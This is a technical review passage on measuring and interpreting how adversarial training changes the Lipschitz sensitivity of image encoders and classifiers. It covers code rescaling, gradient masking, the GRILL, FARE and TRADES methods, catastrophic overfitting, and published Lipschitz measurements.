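An image encoder can have a low sensitivity figure because it is smooth, but also because its codes have merely shrunk or because the search stopped before finding the worst input.

### Smaller codes

An encoder can become less sensitive merely by shrinking its codes, if the decoder scales them back up, as in the one-pixel autoencoder with $z = x/1000$. *Least Volume Analysis* (2024) describes how training can lead to this in autoencoders trained to keep the spread of their codes small. The encoder shrinks the codes almost to zero, and the decoder's weights grow to compensate. The paper proposes capping the decoder's Lipschitz constant so that it cannot scale the tiny differences between codes back up. A training penalty on how far the code moves also rewards shrinking. Freezing the decoder, as Lee and colleagues do, mostly prevents this,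 because a frozen decoder would turn shrunken codes into wrong images.

Codes can also spread out. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) compares standard and Lipschitz-constrained VAEs with two-dimensional codes. The standard VAE's codes stayed close to the prior, while those of the constrained VAEs scattered widely, probably because a decoder with a limited slope needs more distance between the codes of different inputs.

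The raw figure is therefore hard to interpret without the spread of the codes. If $S$ is any sensitivity measure in the units of the code and $\bar z$ is the average code, the correction is

$$S_{\text{rel}} = \frac{S}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\|E(x) - \bar z\|_2^2\right]}$$

Dividing the codes by 10 divides both $S$ and $s$ by 10, so their ratio stays the same. The ratio is also easier to interpret. The codes of two random images are typically $\sqrt{2}\,s$ apart, which is 128 if each of the 8,192 numbers in the running example has a standard deviation of 1. An attack that moves a code by 12.8 therefore moves it a tenth of the typical distance between the codes of two random images.

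Rescaling an encoder also cancels out in robustness certificates. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) computes a safe radius in latent space and divides it by the encoder's Lipschitz constant to get a safe radius for the image. Rescaling changes both the latent radius and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the image radius stays the same.

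Dividing each channel of the code by its own standard deviation is riskier than dividing the whole code by one overall spread. *CHAIN* (2024) proves that per-channel division has a Lipschitz constant of $1/\sigma_{\min}$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest channel standard deviation. If one nearly dead channel has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the rest have 1, a shift of 0.001 in the dead channel counts as much as a shift of 1 in any other channel. The per-channel figure is still useful because many generators are trained on codes normalised this way.

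One might expect a VAE's prior to fix the scale. Averaged over the data, the KL penalty for one number in the code is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[\mu^2] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] - \mathbb{E}[\log \sigma^2] - 1\right)$$

If the encoder rescales $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together, the penalty is smallest when $\mathbb{E}[\mu^2] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2] = 1$. Shrinking the code tenfold from there adds about 1.8 to the penalty for each number in the code. But the loss multiplies the penalty by a weight $\beta$, and some autoencoders use $\beta = 10^{-6}$, so shrinking adds only about two millionths per number to their loss.

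Luebs, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *PoDAR*, using two audio autoencoders. They made each recording randomly louder or quieter and penalised the squared distance between its codes before and after the loudness change, leaving out one channel reserved for loudness. In the autoencoder with a KL weight of $10^{-6}$, the standard deviation of the posterior means fell from 1.482 to 0.395. This shrinkage alone would cut a squared code distance by a factor of 14. With a KL weight of $10^{-4}$, the standard deviation fell only from 0.993 to 0.863. In this second model, $\mathbb{E}[\mu^2] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ was already almost exactly 1 before the change, where the prior term is smallest. The two models also differed in architecture and in the weight of the consistency penalty, so the KL weight may not explain the whole contrast.

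Measurements of the decoder need a similar correction, since the same amount of noise is relatively larger for smaller codes. Luebs and colleagues add noise with the same covariance as the codes to each code, then measure how much the decoded audio deteriorates.

### Codes that carry no information

An encoder that maps every image to the same code has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, point out that a function with a constant near zero everywhere is essentially useless. The VAE version of this problem is posterior collapse, which Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network*, define as an encoder that coincides with the prior and takes no information from the input. The posteriors for a clean and a perturbed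 image are then identical, so the Wasserstein distance and KL divergence between them are both zero.

Partial collapse is harder to notice. An encoder might record only whether a photograph was taken by day or by night. Its codes would be well spread out and a small perturbation would rarely change them, so the encoder would look smooth even by the corrected sensitivity, although no decoder could recover the photograph from its code.

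Such an encoder lacks a minimum response to real differences between inputs. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (2025) formalises this minimum as inverse Lipschitz continuity, which requires the distance between two codes to be at least a fixed fraction of the distance between their inputs. A useful encoder has to meet this condition for pairs of real images while responding little to meaningless perturbations. In practice, this means reporting sensitivity together with reconstruction error on clean held-out images. For an encoder without a decoder, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the codes can replace reconstruction error. In the low-KL autoencoder of Luebs and colleagues, the perceptual similarity of the reconstructions dropped from 4.01 to 3.70 when the codes shrank, so the codes had not merely been rescaled.

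### Searches that find too little

A gradient search can fail to detect that an encoder is very sensitive. In the earlier example $E(x) = \tanh(100(x - 0.1))$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $\tanh(-10)$ to $-1$ at the input 0, and the computed derivative is exactly zero. PGD started from 0 therefore never moves and gives a sensitivity of 0. Yet moving the input to 0.2 shifts the code by 10 times that distance.

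Researchers call this gradient masking and have long studied it in classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sorts the causes in published defences into gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that depend on randomness at test time, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Sampling gradients at many points does not solve the problem. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) considers a network that first rounds its input to 255 levels. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER's sampled estimate treats the network as constant. If the jumps are replaced by steep ramps that each take up a fifth of a step, the slope on the ramps is 5, but four in five random points on that input axis still have zero slope. Goodfellow stresses that CLEVER gives no warning when this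 happens.

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found a related problem in autoencoders. They attribute it to ill-conditioned layers, whose weight matrices have some singular values near zero. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposed Jacobian of each layer in turn, and any component along those weak directions nearly disappears before it reaches the image. Their attack, GRILL, maximises

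$$\Delta(\hat{x}', \hat{x}) \; \sum_{k} \Delta\left(\phi_k(x'), \phi_k(x)\right),$$

where $x'$ is the perturbed image, $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{x}'$ are the reconstructions, $\phi_k$ is the output of the first $k$ layers and $\Delta$ is a distance. By the product rule, the gradient has one part from the reconstruction and another from the layers along the way. If the first part vanishes, the early layers still provide a direction, scaled by the damage to the reconstruction so far.

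The GRILL paper tested five autoencoders, with 2,000 images per attack. GRILL did 38–57% more damage than the best older attack on NVAE, a large VAE with many layers of codes, and 14–16% more on DiffAE, which uses a diffusion model as its decoder. It gained almost nothing on a β-VAE (a small VAE with a heavier KL penalty) or on a masked autoencoder. The results for the two large models fit the explanation, since NVAE has many ill-conditioned layers and DiffAE's encoder has mainly one, at its end. But the paper's first version, which called the attack ALMA, reported a 40% gain on the β-VAE. How much an ordinary attack misses seems to depend a lot on the set-up as well as the model.

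Small singular values alone don't prove that an encoder has hidden sensitivity, because in a linear encoder the code barely responds along those directions. The gradient is misleading only when the response changes as the input moves, as in the tanh example.

A failed search matters most when it affects only one of the models being compared. If an encoder has the same true Lipschitz constant before and after adversarial training, but PGD recovers 90% of it before and only 45% after, the training appears to have halved the encoder's sensitivity.

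Some checks can help detect gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several signs of healthy gradients, including that gradient attacks beat gradient-free ones and that attacks with more iterations succeed more often. Failing such checks is stronger evidence of masking than passing them is of its absence. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defence that passes the usual five-item checklist even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from masked gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that one may never be sure, because the right attack may not have been found yet.

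The checks are still worth running, and they sometimes confirm the original result. Gupta, Chen and colleagues suspected in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) that unverified PGD attacks explained why studies disagreed about whether larger networks are more robust. They added AutoAttack, a suite that includes a gradient-free random search, and an automated test for known attack failures. The larger networks still came out more robust. AutoAttack tries to change the predicted label, but a random search for the largest shift in the code would also work for an encoder.

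### Bounds and settings that change the ranking

An upper bound and a lower bound can rank two encoders in opposite orders. The two-layer network from the previous section has a product of norms of 9 but a true constant of 0.3. For a single layer that doubles its input, both numbers are 2. The two-layer network's product of norms is 4.5 times as large as the single layer's, but its true constant is almost seven times smaller.

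Khromov and Singh tracked both kinds of bound in trained classifiers. Their lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over a set of data points, and their upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, the two were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. In smaller networks, they compared how much the bounds grew during training:

| Hidden-layer width | Growth of lower bound | Growth of upper bound |
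|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63-fold | 66-fold |
| 65,536 | 40-fold | 10-fold |

The wide network stayed far closer to its starting point than the narrow one according to the upper bound, but the difference is much smaller according to the lower bound.

They argue that the lower bound is closer to the true Lipschitz constant. In a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound 389.1, while the largest Jacobian norm among a million points covering the whole input region was 144.2. This is good evidence for ordinary classifiers, but the same may not hold for networks trained against a gradient attack, where masked gradients are a particular worry. Such cases are hard to settle in general. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) prove, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no efficient algorithm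 can guarantee even a rough approximation of the constant in some common norms. We can be certain that the constant fell only if the upper bound after training is below the lower bound before it.

The choice of norm can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one encoder outputs 3 times a single pixel value, and another outputs 0.005 times the sum of all 196,608 pixel values. In the Euclidean norm, their Lipschitz constants are 3 and about 2.2, so the second is smoother. In the maximum norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest change to any pixel value, the constants are 3 and about 983, so the first is smoother.

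Results also depend on the choice of input points. Khromov and Singh warn that the average Jacobian norm can be far below the maximum, so the average alone cannot support a claim about the Lipschitz constant. Training images are a poor choice for an encoder trained to be insensitive at those images, though the choice doesn't always matter. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) finds that the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rises and then falls with model size on training, validation and random inputs.

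The direction of the perturbation also matters. The code should change when one plausible photograph becomes another, such as when a head turns slightly, but not when pixel noise is added. A single worst-case sensitivity measure doesn't distinguish between these changes, so it can improve because the encoder has become worse at telling real images apart.

### Pictures

Many papers support claims of smoothness with plots. Lee and colleagues publish both kinds discussed here, the first of which is made with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions so that neighbours stay close. The weight of point $j$ as a neighbour of point $i$ is proportional to $\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and the weights for each $i$ sum to 1. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all the weights for a given $i$ by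 the same factor, which cancels when they are scaled to sum to 1. Multiplying every distance by a constant also leaves the weights unchanged, because t-SNE adjusts each $\sigma_i$ to keep the effective number of neighbours fixed.

For example, points at distance 1 within a cluster and 2 between clusters have squared distances of 1 and 4. Adding 99 to each gives 100 and 103, or distances of 10 and about 10.15. The clusters are now barely separated, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that for every clustered dataset there is another that gives the same plot, with clusters as weakly separated as one likes. They built one for a set of 2,638 single-cell genetic measurements, and its plot was hard to tell from the original. They also prove that two datasets with nearly identical distances can give completely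 different plots. A t-SNE plot in which clean and noisy codes sit closer together is therefore not evidence that the noise moves the codes less. Computing the shift directly takes less work than drawing the plot.

The second kind of picture is a loss surface, which plots the squared distance the code moves when an image is perturbed along two random directions, with the heights normalised. Random directions are usually far from the direction that moves the code most. If each surface is divided by its own maximum, the plot also loses its original height, which measures sensitivity. A linear encoder that multiplies its input by a million then produces the same smooth bowl as one that multiplies it by 0.001. The surface can still show bumps and cliffs, but only along the two directions plotted.

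### The numbers to report

A before-and-after comparison needs a third encoder, one that received the same amount of extra training on unperturbed images. The bounds in Khromov and Singh's experiments rose as training went on, so extra steps can change an encoder's sensitivity whether or not the inputs are adversarial. For all three encoders, a convincing comparison would report:

- the largest code shift found within the budget, divided by the spread of the codes, as a median and a maximum over held-out images, in a stated norm and at two or three radii
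- the spread of the codes itself
- the code shift under random noise of the same size, also divided by the spread
- the largest shift from a search with many more steps and restarts, and from one without gradients
- reconstruction error on clean held-out images, or the accuracy of a simple classifier on the codes if there is no decoder

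## Why should adversarial training reduce sensitivity at all?

Adversarial training lowers the loss on perturbed inputs. Its objective contains no Jacobian or Lipschitz constant, so any effect on an encoder's sensitivity must be indirect. A linear approximation of the loss shows how this effect could arise, and why sensitivity may fall less in the encoder than in the network's final output.

### The gradient penalty inside the worst-case loss

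For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)$$

The adversary wants the last term to be as large as possible. If every pixel value may change by at most $\epsilon$, the pixels can be treated one at a time. Each moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own gradient's sign and adds $\epsilon$ times the size of that gradient to the loss. Summing over all pixels gives

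$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. For example, if the gradient is $(0.5, -0.2)$ and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the worst perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1)$, and it raises the loss by 0.07. This is exactly the perturbation that the fast gradient sign method computes. With a Euclidean budget of the same size, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the Euclidean length of the gradient, or 0.054.

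Lowering the worst-case loss means lowering the ordinary loss and the input gradient together. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves a version of this for training on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. The penalty on the input gradient then has weight $\epsilon/2$, and the approximation error shrinks faster than $\epsilon$.

Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, interpret the ordinary loss as putting the decision boundary in the right place and the gradient penalty as smoothing the classifier by lowering its local Lipschitz constant around the data. For cross-entropy loss, the input gradient equals $-\nabla_x p_y / p_y$, where $p_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label. The penalty therefore acts on the slope of that one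 probability, which is very different from the slope of a code with thousands of numbers.

### Why the encoder can escape the penalty

Suppose the network consists of an encoder $E$ followed by some later layers that compute the loss from the code. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L = J_E^\top g,$$

where $J_E$ is the encoder's Jacobian and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the code. The penalty is $\epsilon \, \|J_E^\top g\|_1$, so it only measures how far the code moves in the direction $g$.

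If the toy encoder has Jacobian $\text{diag}(3, 0.5)$ and the loss depends only on the second number in the code, with $g = (0, 1)$, then $J_E^\top g = (0, 0.5)$, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.05. The encoder triples any change along its most sensitive direction, but the penalty would be the same whatever that factor was.

This is a realistic worry for classifiers. Suppose a classifier assigns 10 classes by applying a single linear layer to an 8,192-number code. Its loss depends only on the differences between the 10 class scores, which depend on at most 9 directions in the code. Changes along the remaining directions, at least 8,183 of them, don't affect the loss, however strong the attack. Training may still make the encoder less sensitive in those directions, because they share most of its weights with the other 9, but the objective doesn't directly penalise sensitivity there.

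The penalty can also fall because $g$ shrinks. If the later layers become flatter and $g$ drops to $(0, 0.5)$, the penalty halves to 0.025 with the encoder unchanged. $g$ also shrinks as a classifier grows more confident in the correct class, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label. Lee and colleagues avoid this in their autoencoder by freezing the decoder, so only the encoder can adapt.

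### Attacking the code itself

The alternative is to leave the later layers out and look for the perturbation that moves the code furthest. With a Euclidean budget,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} \|E(x + \delta) - E(x)\|_2^2 \approx \epsilon^2 \, \|J_E\|_2^2.$$

Training against this attack penalises the squared spectral norm of the Jacobian. For the toy encoder with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attack changes only the first input, which the loss-based attack ignored. This moves the code by 0.3, so the penalty is $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

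| | Loss-based attack | Code-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary maximises | The loss | The distance the code moves |
| Approximate penalty for a Euclidean budget | $\epsilon \, \lVert J_E^\top g \rVert_2$ | $\epsilon^2 \, \lVert J_E \rVert_2^2$ |
| Value in the toy example | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Effect of tripling the first gain from 3 to 9 | None | Penalty rises to 0.81 |
| Effect of dividing the code by 10 and multiplying it back in the later layers | None | Penalty falls to 0.0009 |

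*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) makes the connection to the spectral norm exact for ReLU networks. These networks are linear within small regions of input space. Inside one region, the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}\|J\delta\|_2^2$ with respect to $\delta$ is $J^\top J \delta$, so each PGD step is a round of power iteration. The theorem requires all allowed perturbations to stay inside one region and the step size to be very large, so that each step depends only on the latest gradient. The theorem is about class scores, but the argument also applies to the codes of a ReLU encoder.

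Roth and colleagues also cover budgets in other norms. If the budget limits the change to each input coordinate and the code distance stays Euclidean, the penalty uses a different operator norm, which is NP-hard to compute exactly. For the toy encoder, a budget of 0.1 per coordinate can move the code by 0.304.

They use the same result to explain why training with one-step attacks or gradient penalties protects poorly against stronger attacks. Each method makes only one backward pass, starting from an output direction set by the loss, which may not be the direction in which the network is most sensitive. An attack on the output distance can correct its direction over several rounds.

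As the table's bottom row shows, an encoder can satisfy a code-based attack by shrinking its codes. One remedy is to compare the perturbed code with a fixed target. *Robust CLIP* (2024) does this for the image encoder of CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into a shared space. Its method, FARE, minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|E(x + \delta) - E_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2,$$

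where $E_{\text{orig}}$ is a frozen copy of the encoder from before the training. Shrinking the codes would now raise the loss. If the maximum is at most $\tau^2$, then both the clean and the perturbed code lie within $\tau$ of the original code, so they are at most $2\tau$ apart. FARE therefore limits the encoder's sensitivity and preserves the codes that other models already rely on.

TeCoA, an older method, is loss-based: it trains the same encoder by classifying perturbed images against text descriptions of the classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes FARE as a response to TeCoA's overfitting.

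A code-based penalty can also target the Lipschitz ratio directly. In *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, Terjék (2019) searches for the nearby input with the largest ratio of output change to input change, and penalises the ratio only where it exceeds a chosen limit. He developed the method for a network inside a GAN, and suggested that earlier attempts had failed because randomly chosen pairs of inputs give ratios far below the largest one. He also randomises the perturbation length so that the penalty applies at several radii.

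### TRADES

TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), combines an ordinary loss on clean images with a consistency term:

$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(x + \delta)\right)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $\beta$ is a weight. The attack in the second term needs no label, because it searches for the perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction most, whether or not the prediction was right.

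The KL divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and cannot be negative, so it has no linear term there. Helland and VanHoudnos therefore expand it to second order:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \, \delta^\top J_p^\top \, \text{diag}(1/p) \, J_p \, \delta,$$

where $J_p$ is the Jacobian of the probabilities with respect to the input. The penalty grows with $\epsilon^2$ and covers all the class probabilities, whereas ordinary adversarial training penalises only the gradient for the correct class. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes the two arguments of the KL divergence in the opposite order, but to second order this makes no difference.

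For an encoder, though, TRADES has the same limitation as a loss-based attack. If the probabilities don't depend on the first number in the toy code, TRADES does not penalise the encoder's gain of 3 there either. Applying the consistency term to the code instead of the probabilities turns TRADES into a code-based attack.

Helland and VanHoudnos prove that a small enough TRADES penalty throughout a region limits the Lipschitz constant of the class probabilities there. Their proof does not support their further claim that the same limit holds for the class scores, which the softmax turns into probabilities. They argue that the softmax never enlarges a change, but this only means that a bound on the scores also applies to the probabilities, not the reverse. For instance, if two scores are $1000x$ and 0, then near $x = 0.1$ the probability of the top class is almost exactly 1 and barely changes,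 while its score has a slope of 1,000. An encoder sits even further back in the network, so a smooth output is correspondingly weak evidence that the encoder is smooth.

In one extreme case in their experiments, TRADES with $\beta = 10{,}000$ produced a classifier that labelled every image as a ship. It was perfectly insensitive to its input but useless, much like an encoder whose codes carry no information.

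### Where the approximation holds

All these penalties act near the data. Roth and colleagues checked this by adding noise to inputs and counting how many ReLU units switched on or off. Adversarial training made the units considerably more stable around test images, but had no effect around points drawn at random from the whole input space. A network's global Lipschitz constant can therefore stay large even when adversarial training works well.

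The argument also doesn't cover what happens just beyond the budget. Yang and colleagues found that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual budget is 0.031. The protected neighbourhoods of two such images are therefore at least 0.15 apart. A classifier could be constant in both neighbourhoods and jump abruptly between them, and adversarial training would not penalise the jump.

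Within the budget, the accuracy of the linear approximation depends on curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the approximation error is at most $\lambda \|\delta\|_2^2 / 2$. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses a bound for smooth losses to argue that the approximation is good when perturbations are small. But changing every value of a 256 by 256 photograph by 8 brightness levels produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 14. The error could then be as large as $97\lambda$, so even with a curvature of 0.01, the approximation of the loss could be off by about 1.

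The loss function can add a lot of curvature even if the encoder is linear. Suppose the correct class leads by 10, but moving the input by 1 in the worst direction reduces this lead by 1,000. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-10})$, which is almost zero, and its gradient is only about 0.045. With a budget of 0.1, the linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by 0.0045, but the lead actually falls to $-90$ and the loss rises to 90.

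Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, that the local Lipschitz constant around an input can be arbitrarily large, however small the loss and however large the margin at that input. Adversarial training with PGD handles the kind of cliff in my example better than a gradient penalty does, because PGD follows the sign of the gradient and then evaluates the actual loss.

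Researchers disagree about how much of adversarial training's effect a gradient penalty can reproduce. In Helland and VanHoudnos's comparison on CIFAR-10, models trained with the approximate penalties were less robust than adversarially trained ones and had the lowest clean accuracy of all. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) came close to state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet by penalising only the gradient at clean images, but the result depended critically on smooth activation functions. This is consistent with the role of curvature, because the slope of a ReLU network can change abruptly just outside the point where the penalty measures it.

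Training with a multi-step attack seems to make the linear approximation more accurate as training proceeds. Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear for perturbations up to about the size used in training, even in adversarial directions, while normally trained networks did not.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with a one-step attack can instead increase sensitivity. The attack finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is close to linear within the budget, so training can reduce the attack's success by making the loss more curved. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose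 from 43.5% to 86.7%.

They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a random point within the budget. A value of 1 means that the two gradients point in the same direction. Alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image had become almost useless for predicting how the loss changes nearby.

The same collapse occurred in a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise, so tiny input changes switched many ReLU units on or off. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

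Starting the one-step attack from a random point delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that this works mainly by making the perturbations shorter, which reduces the error of the linear approximation, and not by making them more diverse, as an earlier explanation held. Cutting the step from 8 levels to 7, without any randomness, gave 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step. At a budget of 10 levels, training with the random start collapsed to 0%.

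Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at large budgets, but made training about three times slower than the plain one-step method. GradAlign compares only the directions of gradients, so it keeps the loss linear but doesn't make it flat. A linear function with a slope of 1,000 has perfect alignment, so the reduction in sensitivity still has to come from the adversarial loss.

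The training loss changes little when robustness collapses. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on one-step attacks and saved it every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. Robust accuracy dropped by 69–77% along the way, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, so minimising it would have done almost nothing to push the weights back.

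Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that a network's early layers changed first and most. The largest singular values of their convolution kernels nearly tripled, while later layers changed much less. Removing the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers cut accuracy under the one-step attack by 22 percentage points, which suggests that the false robustness depended on those weights. The study perturbed each layer's weights, not its inputs, so it did not directly measure how sensitive a code is to its input. But an encoder consists of a network's early layers, so one-step training could plausibly make it more sensitive.

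Training with multi-step attacks makes this collapse much less likely, though not impossible. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD training collapse at larger budgets, while ten-step training held up. Weak attacks are also unreliable for checking the result. In Pan's collapsed network, robust accuracy appeared to rise to 86% when measured with a three-step PGD attack, and a sensitivity search that stops after a few steps could similarly underestimate sensitivity.

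## Are adversarially trained classifiers and image encoders measurably smoother?

The outputs of adversarially trained classifiers are far less sensitive to input changes than those of ordinary classifiers, often by a factor of ten or more. There are fewer measurements for internal representations, where the size of the effect seems to depend on what the attacks targeted during training.

### The outputs of classifiers

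Yang and colleagues made the main early measurement in 2020, using MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones. On each dataset they trained the same network six ways, then ran their ten-step search for the steepest input near each test image.

Three of the six ways were ordinary training, adversarial training and TRADES. Gradient regularisation penalises the squared length of the loss gradient at clean images. Local linearity regularisation mainly penalises the gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the budget. Robust self-training adds a weighted adversarial loss to the ordinary loss on clean images. These are the results on the two harder datasets, with accuracies and gaps in percent:

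| Training | CIFAR-10 Lipschitz | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap | Restricted ImageNet Lipschitz | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81 | 0.00 | 6.19 | 32,228.51 | 93.47 | 7.89 | 4.25 |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.53 | 80.74 | 21.32 | 14.16 | 886.75 | 88.51 | 62.14 | 2.61 |
| Local linearity | 94.68 | 91.44 | 22.05 | 8.56 | 4,795.66 | 93.44 | 52.62 | 5.32 |
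| Self-training, weight 2 | 23.80 | 83.87 | 41.75 | 15.86 | 394.40 | 91.14 | 81.41 | 4.87 |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51 | 43.51 | 16.33 | 287.97 | 90.33 | 82.25 | 5.90 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96 | 43.66 | 14.80 | 2,144.66 | 92.27 | 79.90 | 5.13 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46 | 48.58 | 14.47 | 200.90 | 88.92 | 82.13 | 4.42 |

Adversarial training cut the empirical Lipschitz constant 16-fold on CIFAR-10 and 112-fold on Restricted ImageNet. TRADES with β = 6 cut it 33-fold and 160-fold. A weak search for the constant is unlikely to explain reductions this large. When Yang and colleagues repeated the accuracy tests with a stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn, the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 43.51% to 42.11%. The network trained with local linearity regularisation lost a third of its robust accuracy, falling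 from 22.05% to 14.58%, so its Lipschitz constant of 94.68 may be too low.

The smoother networks were less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network still classified 99.84% of its training images correctly, so its larger gap between training and test accuracy comes almost entirely from lower test accuracy. On perturbed images the gap was much wider, with about 93% training accuracy and 43.51% test accuracy.

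### Scores or probabilities?

Yang and colleagues define $f$ only as a continuous function with one output per class, without specifying whether the outputs are raw class scores or softmax probabilities. They are probably raw scores, judging by the size of the ratios. Probabilities can change by at most 2 in total, because whatever one class loses the others gain. With probabilities, an average ratio of 32,228 would require the search to find its steepest points within about 0.00006 of the original image, but its steps on Restricted ImageNet are 0.001 long.

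If $f$ is the raw scores, part of the drop may be a change of scale. Multiplying all class scores by 10 changes no predicted label but makes the constant ten times larger. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores, and Yang and colleagues did not limit this with weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Adversarial training discourages large scores because a confident mistake on a perturbed image incurs a high loss.

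A classifier from their own theory shows how much scale matters. To prove that a smooth, robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are well separated, they define the score for class $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, \text{class } i)}{r},$$

where the lowest score wins and $r$ is half the smallest distance between two classes. For the CIFAR-10 training images $r$ is 0.106. Each score can change by at most $1/r \approx 9.4$ per unit of input change, so the sum over ten classes can reach 94. That is more than three times the constant of the adversarially trained network. Yet no perturbation smaller than 0.106 changes the label of any training image, and the usual budget is only 0.031. The adversarially trained network misclassifies more than half of the test images within that budget.

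So the constants in the table can't be compared safely without the margins between class scores, which Yang and colleagues don't report. Robust accuracy, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, rose from 0% to 43.51%. Sensitivity relative to the margin therefore fell for many images, though not necessarily 16-fold.

### What the rest of the numbers show

The Lipschitz constant predicts robustness only roughly. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation gave a constant of 28.53, close to adversarial training's 26.23, but half the robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, the network trained with TRADES at β = 1 had more than twice the constant of the gradient-regularised one, yet its robust accuracy was 18 points higher. Smaller margins in the gradient-regularised networks would explain this, and so would a search that underestimates their constants more. Even among the robust methods, a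 lower constant doesn't always go with higher robustness. When the weight on the adversarial loss in self-training rose from 0.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 39.58% to 41.75% and the constant rose from 20.67 to 23.80.

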